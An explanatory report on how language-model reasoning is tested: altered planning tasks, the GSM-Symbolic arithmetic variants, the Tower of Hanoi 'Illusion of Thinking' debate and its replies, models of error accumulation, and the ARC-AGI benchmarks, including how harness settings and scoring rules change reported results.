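Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns because the number of tasks it solved fell from 210 to one. That conclusion still looks right for GPT-4.

A smaller drop may mean that a model can plan but loses track of unfamiliar vocabulary, as R1 apparently did. Asking the model to translate first, or giving it a dictionary, helps test whether this is the cause.

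Even when the score holds steady, the model may have recognised the puzzle, as Gemini did with four of the eight. Rewriting the rules, as Bohnet and colleagues did, makes that less likely. Puzzles absent from the training data would be better still, but it is hard to be sure that a puzzle is new when so many share the same structure.

Renaming also does not test some parts of planning that are difficult even with ordinary names. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) kept the original action names so that their program could read the plans. They compared writing a whole plan in advance with acting one step at a time, where a single impossible action ended the attempt. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance but only 40% by acting step by step. Acting step by step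 should be no harder, because an agent can ask for the full description, write a plan and then carry it out. Most of the agents started acting without checking the current state, and impossible actions ended most of the failed attempts.

Planning also includes recognising when no plan exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals, it correctly called 27% of them unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54%. On the renamed version, it recognised only 16% and called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, which included small and older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10% of the time. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can recognise unsolvable tasks.

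## Altered arithmetic problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers can alter a school arithmetic problem much as they alter a planning task, by changing the words and numbers and keeping the logic. A group at Apple did so in October 2024 and concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. In June 2025 an overlapping group made puzzles longer without changing their rules, and reported that even reasoning models' accuracy collapses once the puzzles pass a certain size. Several replies followed within weeks. Much of the argument is about whether a model fails on a long puzzle because it doesn't know how to solve it or because it knows how but makes a mistake along the way.

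### School problems with the details changed

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,800 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GPT-4o gets 95% of the test questions right, but the collection is so popular that copies may have reached the model's training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, and with conditions that keep the answer sensible. They filled every template 50 times to make 50 exams of 100 questions each.

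The problems in another set, GSM-NoOp, have an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One of these problems is about picking kiwis. The middle row below is an invented example of what a template can produce.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many has he got? | 190 |
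| New names and numbers | Maya picks 36 plums on Monday, 51 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday twice as many as on Monday. How many has she got? | 159 |
| Irrelevant clause | The plain version, plus the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

When the problem included the irrelevant clause, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, correctly calculated that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, but then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Llama 3 8B made the same mistake.

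The researchers also lengthened the problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the same call costs $24. The longest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
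|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

### Which drops are larger than chance

The evidence from new names and numbers alone is weak. GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point and o1-mini's rose slightly. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues used the wrong statistical test, because it treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although that score also depends on luck. A model that is right 87% of the time will score between about 84 and 90 on most 100-question exams. In a revised version of its paper, the Apple team accepts that its results are not statistically significant under its critics' assumptions,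 but rejects those assumptions.

The two sides also disagree about the spread of scores. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results on the 50 exams were more than 12 points apart, which the Apple team found striking. But if the model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would be about 4.1 points, more than the measured 3.0. The team replies that this is the wrong comparison, because someone who understands a problem gets it right whatever names it uses, so the spread should be close to zero.

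Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, which can make a problem slightly harder. Gemma 2 9B got 1.7% of its individual calculations wrong on the altered questions and 1.1% on the originals. Over a four-step problem, that difference accounts for about two of the eight points it lost.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the altered ones. This could be a sign of contamination. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be a little easier than the altered versions, nearly every model would show a drop.

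Chance can't explain the effect of the irrelevant clause, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 19. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause usually made little difference. This looks like pattern matching in the sense used here. School problems rarely contain a useless number, so a model can do well in training by using every number in the problem.

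Some of the added clauses are arguably unfair. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, and a careful person might do the same. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain other mistakes. Given today's prices for some school supplies and told that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

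Training models to reason helped unevenly. With the irrelevant clause, o1-preview scored 14 points more than GPT-4o, but o1-mini scored only three more. o1-preview also lost almost no accuracy on the longer problems. o1-preview and o1-mini were the first reasoning models, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of 2026. On renamed planning tasks, later reasoning models lost far less accuracy than o1-preview did.

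### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests whose difficulty they could control. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that the older questions were in the training data. They chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move *n* disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.
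- Checker Jumping: *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours, and have to swap sides. A checker may slide into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour, but never move backwards. This takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
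- Blocks World: merge two stacks of blocks into one in a given order. The number of moves grows roughly in line with the number of blocks.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's chat model V3. For some tests it added o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to about 64,000 tokens. A simulator played through the moves, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal.

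On the smallest puzzles, the chat models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero, which the researchers call collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, and failed almost every time from eight disks, which take 255. In River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

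Two further findings attracted most of the attention. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit. This effect was strongest in o3-mini. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt also didn't improve accuracy in Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The paper concludes that the models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

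### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the models were running out of output tokens. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full list for *n* disks takes about 10 × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1). Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so the output limit matters only from thirteen disks up. An earlier version of the comment said that models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, because it assumed that they rewrite the whole list at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected version says that models stop before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

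This explains some failures but not the typical one. When an answer is cut short, its moves are correct up to the point where it stops, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early on. With ten disks, the first illegal move usually came at around move 100 of 1,023. They have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks, and accuracy still collapses. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found a collapse at seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, even though no answer was cut short.

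Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was right. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study had counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out and argues that the finding still holds, because the models were already failing at three pairs.

The comment also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did very well on fifteen disks when asked for a program that prints the 32,767 moves. The program took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because the standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. The result shows that the models knew the method, but because the program is so widely published, it doesn't show that they could have worked the method out for themselves.

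Apple's experiment with the supplied procedure supports the same conclusion. If the models had failed at Hanoi because they didn't know the method, giving it to them should have helped, but it didn't. The Checker Jumping version is less informative than the paper suggests, because the supplied "algorithm" is only to try every possible move and back up when stuck, which still leaves the model to do the whole search.

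Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Hanoi test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole problem. Its reasoning per request also became shorter on puzzles it couldn't solve, which supports Apple's finding about effort. This shortening now looks well established, but the researchers' suggestion that the model gives up on tasks it judges hopeless is a guess.

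### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is about 69 steps at *p* = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the length ten times greater. (Researchers use the same 50% mark to measure the length of real work tasks.)

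For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

In each column, the success rate collapses even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A graph of success rate against the number of disks will therefore show a sudden fall even for a solver that understands the puzzle perfectly but makes one slip in a thousand moves.

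*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. It proposes that real reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. It found abrupt drops in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But the paper also gives the *p*<sup>n</sup> formula for Hanoi and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse, so for that puzzle at least, the test can't distinguish real reasoning from pattern matching.

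However, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results exactly. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take roughly 100 moves, which requires a *p* of at least 0.993. At that rate, failed attempts at eight disks should typically go wrong around move 77 or later, but they went wrong around move 40 or 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed before move 50 on twelve disks, though it got past move 100 on ten. The error rate is therefore higher on larger puzzles, even in the early moves. The drop in reasoning effort may partly explain this, since a model that reasons less about a larger puzzle is likely to make more mistakes per move.

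Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including long addition, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their account, a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one, is always slightly off. The inaccuracies build up with length, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate *r*, and the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When that number is two, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

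$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Suppose this curve and the constant-error curve both pass through 50% accuracy at the same length. At half that length, a constant error rate gives 71% and this formula gives 94%. At twice that length, the constant error rate gives 25% and this formula gives 16%. Under this formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a collapse of reasoning. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it deviated systematically on some and failed completely on one.

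### LeCun's argument, and models that follow a plan

Part of LeCun's case against language models is that their errors accumulate, an argument he presented in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. If every token has some fixed chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially with length.

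The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects itself, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper tests how models behave over many steps, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it sees a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

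Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, though, even the best of the small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large chat models stayed almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. A model trained to continue text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake. LeCun was too optimistic about chat models on this point, because their errors lead to more errors.

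By contrast, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their chains of thought didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to check their earlier work was less reliable. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up their context window, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

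The researchers also measured how many additions a model can do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps | Error rate this implies, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Large chat models such as DeepSeek-V3 completed at most six steps without a chain of thought. One weakness of the task is that a model can in theory add many numbers in parallel rather than one after another, but a version with matrix multiplication gave similar results.

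So LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from his formula. Under the formula, any fixed error rate sets a limit on length, but that limit has moved from a handful of steps to thousands. The formula also applies poorly to single tokens. A model that is right 80% of the time after writing 20,000 tokens can make a fatal error only about once every 90,000 tokens. Reasoning models make many mistakes in a chain of thought and then correct them, so most of their errors aren't fatal. The argument works best where the model can't revise what it has written, as in a final list of Hanoi moves.

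### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi takes hardly any planning for someone who knows the trick. On every other turn, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the turns between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The solver needs to know only the current position and the previous move.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small chat model. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the software called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were badly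 formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more often wrong.

The voting has a large effect. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion, so a run of a million moves succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero. This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake at the same step. To check this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times.

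Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had failed at eight disks when it gave a few moves at a time. Meyerson and colleagues' model probably did better because they gave it the strategy and the previous move, so it didn't have to track its place in the solution. Their result shows that a language model can be part of a system that reliably carries out a plan. It isn't evidence of planning, because people chose the strategy and divided up the work.

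River Crossing separates the two abilities better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works and few sequences succeed. Gemini did worst and used the most tokens on this much shorter problem, where the difficulty was finding a solution. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed on three pairs, so that part of the collapse did not extend to a stronger model.

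Few studies make this distinction at every step. *LEAD* (2026) does so for Hanoi and Checker Jumping by giving the model the best strategy and asking for both the move and the resulting position. This makes it possible to distinguish a wrong move from a correct move whose result the model recorded incorrectly.

Newer models still fail on long chains of steps when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 an artificial task of adjustable depth, unrelated to Apple's puzzles. At depth 15, Sol solved all ten problems and Opus six. At depth 127, each solved 3 of 100, and at depth 255 Sol solved one and Opus none. With tools, the score at great depth was 44 out of 50. A model with tools still has to find a procedure, but a program can carry out the hundreds of steps.

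## ARC-AGI: grid puzzles and games with unstated rules

The Tower of Hanoi has a textbook solution, so a model that solves it may only be repeating that solution. AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks so that models couldn't rely on known solutions. Every task has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples or, in the newest version, by playing a game without instructions. Models now score nearly 100% on all three versions, but the same model can score 63% or 99.9% on the games, depending on whether the test software lets it keep its earlier reasoning.

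### Skill, and how fast a system acquires it

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a program almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best Go players but could do nothing else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people who have never played anything similar become equally good at a card game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

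A fair test has to limit how much earlier knowledge helps. ARC-AGI relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two defences against memorisation. Each task is unique, so remembering the answer to another one doesn't help, and each has only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical learning that works on large datasets. The foundation also doesn't publish the tasks it uses for official scores.

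### A puzzle, and two rules that fit it

This puzzle is invented and smaller than real ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each example shows a grid before and after the rule is applied, and the solver has to complete the test grid.

```
Example 1

. . . . .         . . . . .
. # # # .         . # # # .
. # . # .    →    . # o # .
. # # # .         . # # # .
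. . . . .         . . . . .

Example 2

# # # # . . . .         # # # # . . . .
# . . # . # # .         # o o # . # # .
# # # # . # . .    →    # # # # . # . .
. . . . . # # .         . . . . . # # .

Test

# # # # . # # #
# . . # . # . #
# . . . . # . #    →    ?
# # # # . # # #
```

After the first example, the rule could be "put an o in the middle of the grid". The second example rules that out. Its open shape on the right stays empty, which suggests that an o goes in every cell inside a closed outline. In the test grid, the left outline has a gap, so only the two cells inside the right outline get an o.

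Another rule fits both examples: put an o in any empty cell that has a # somewhere above, below, to the left and to the right of it. On the test grid, this rule would also fill the left outline and its gap, which makes five wrong cells, and one is enough to fail. Most people would choose the first rule without noticing the other, because "inside" is a familiar idea. A program that searches for rules has no such preference unless it learns one or someone builds one in.

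Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit representing a colour. The benchmark therefore tests their reasoning about text more than their visual perception, although it looks visual to people.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that a system can solve the puzzles by combining known operations, without exploring, because each puzzle has one right answer and gives the solver all the information from the start. For example, the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples.

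### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

GPT-4o solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1, although it scored 69% on the university-level questions in MMMU. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score among entries written for the benchmark rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. Much of the gain came from test-time training, which trains a model further on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers.

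In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize first put the cost at about $20 per task and later raised its estimate to about $200. With 172 times as much computation, the model reached 87.5%. Chollet treated this as a breakthrough because years of making models larger had barely raised the score. But he noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* quotes his conclusion that "ARC-AGI is not an acid test for AGI".

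OpenAI later sold a different version of o3, which scored 53.0% at medium reasoning effort, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next set of puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the offline contest

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles need more steps. They may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what a symbol means. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The early scores below come from the ARC-AGI-2 paper and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

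| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, from the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, from the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium effort (May 2025) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% |

ARC Prize often says that humans score 100%, by which it means that at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. This is a check that the tasks are fair. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The best models now score far higher than the average person on both.

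The foundation itself doubts that these scores measure only the ability to adapt to new tasks. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC-AGI colours for those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model must have seen the format in training, though not necessarily the private tasks, whose answers are not public. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers can also raise scores less directly, by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. If so, a high score still shows reasoning over several steps, but it is much weaker evidence of the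 efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest in which entries must work offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. In 2025 the winning team, from NVIDIA, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on synthetic puzzles and again at test time. It scored 24.03% at a cost of about $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) report that the foundation announced Yi-Chia Chen as the winner on 4 December 2026, with a score of 91.25%. Three other teams also passed 85%. These scores come from the fully private set, which the foundation shares with only a few trusted partners, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain them.

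*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how one top-ranked system works, which scored 87.22% on the leaderboard visible during the contest. Several copies of a language model work separately on each puzzle. Each copy writes a short program that turns the input grid into the output grid, and tests it on the examples. For the puzzle above, the program might start from the empty cells at the edge, mark every empty cell it can reach, and put an o in the remaining empty cells. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the candidate solutions and revises the answers.

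Running a program on the examples rules out many bad guesses, but the "# in all four directions" rule would also pass that check. Comparing programs from independent agents is a sensible precaution, since programs that agree on the examples may give different answers on the test.

The underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is open and has 176 billion parameters. To run it on four modest graphics processors within the twelve-hour limit, the system removes parts of the network and stores most of the rest at three bits per number. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

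### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games, which answers the objection that a solver never has to explore. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but it gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, the first easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

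*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test:

- Exploration: acting in order to get information.
- Modelling: turning observations into a model that predicts what an action will do.
- Goal-setting: working out what counts as winning.
- Planning and execution: finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

The PDDL planning tasks test only the last of these, because the task files supply the rules and the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro had rivalled the best conventional planners on such tasks, yet it scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a trial contest the year before, a small specialised network scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions change the picture and trying as many as it could.

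To make the games new, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions for both. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games that it uses to test companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private games reserved for its offline contest. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. Either way, scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

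### Scoring by the number of moves

The score measures how many actions the player needs. Suppose an agent takes *a* actions to finish a level, and *h* is the median among the human testers who finished it. The score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. There is also an upper limit, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. (The paper's text puts it at 115%, although the printed formula squares 1.15 and so allows about 132%.)

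Later levels count for more. With five levels, the score for a game is

$$E=\frac{S_1+2S_2+3S_3+4S_4+5S_5}{15}$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the human baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent finishes them in 10, 40 and 30, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 100%, so its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3)/15, or 30%. A further rule stops a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels finished, in this case 6/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

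A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that a model solved 38% of the games. The human baseline is hard to match because it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

This rule counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can simulate a hundred moves in its reasoning without adding to its count. This rewards planning over trial and error, and makes the score depend on how much of that reasoning the model can keep from one move to the next.

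### Remembering the last move

The foundation's original harness was deliberately simple. It told the model that it was playing a game and should win, then asked for one action at a time. The model's visible reply carried over to the next turn, but its private reasoning did not.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the semi-private games under these conditions in July 2026. OpenAI examined the attempts and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model had to work the game out again after every action, with only a record of its moves and brief notes to help. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 boards.

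OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation, and compaction summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. These two scores are directly comparable because they are for the same model and the same games. The 7.78% score and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% both come from the semi-private set, so the 38.3% doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, although some coverage suggested it did.

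Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own compaction.

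In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. More thinking per move can partly make up for lost memory, but not well. The one odd result is that Astra did better with no effort than with low effort in the Standard harness. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking into the notes it keeps, but this is a guess.

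The adapter run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at $18,817, or about $342 per game, compared with $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of about a point in the adapter column mean little.

Other leading models show the same gap. The Standard figures below come from Faisal's report, except for GPT-6 Astra's. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't label the harness, but its figure for Fable 5.2 is far above the Standard one, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

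| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness even changes the order. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 is ahead by eleven points without it.

### Harnesses built for the games

Some developers built harnesses that do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which GPT-5.6 Sol builds a working simulation of each game and attaches a prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch also tests the prediction. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in the foundation's harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% in Strands Agents' own harness and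 100% in NVIDIA's AVO harness.

Only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games, so outside results like these almost certainly come from the public ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats its ARC-AGI-3 entries as self-reported scores on the public games. A perfect score on those games is weak evidence by itself. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

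The testing procedure can also raise scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a different model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result, whereas a human tester got one attempt.

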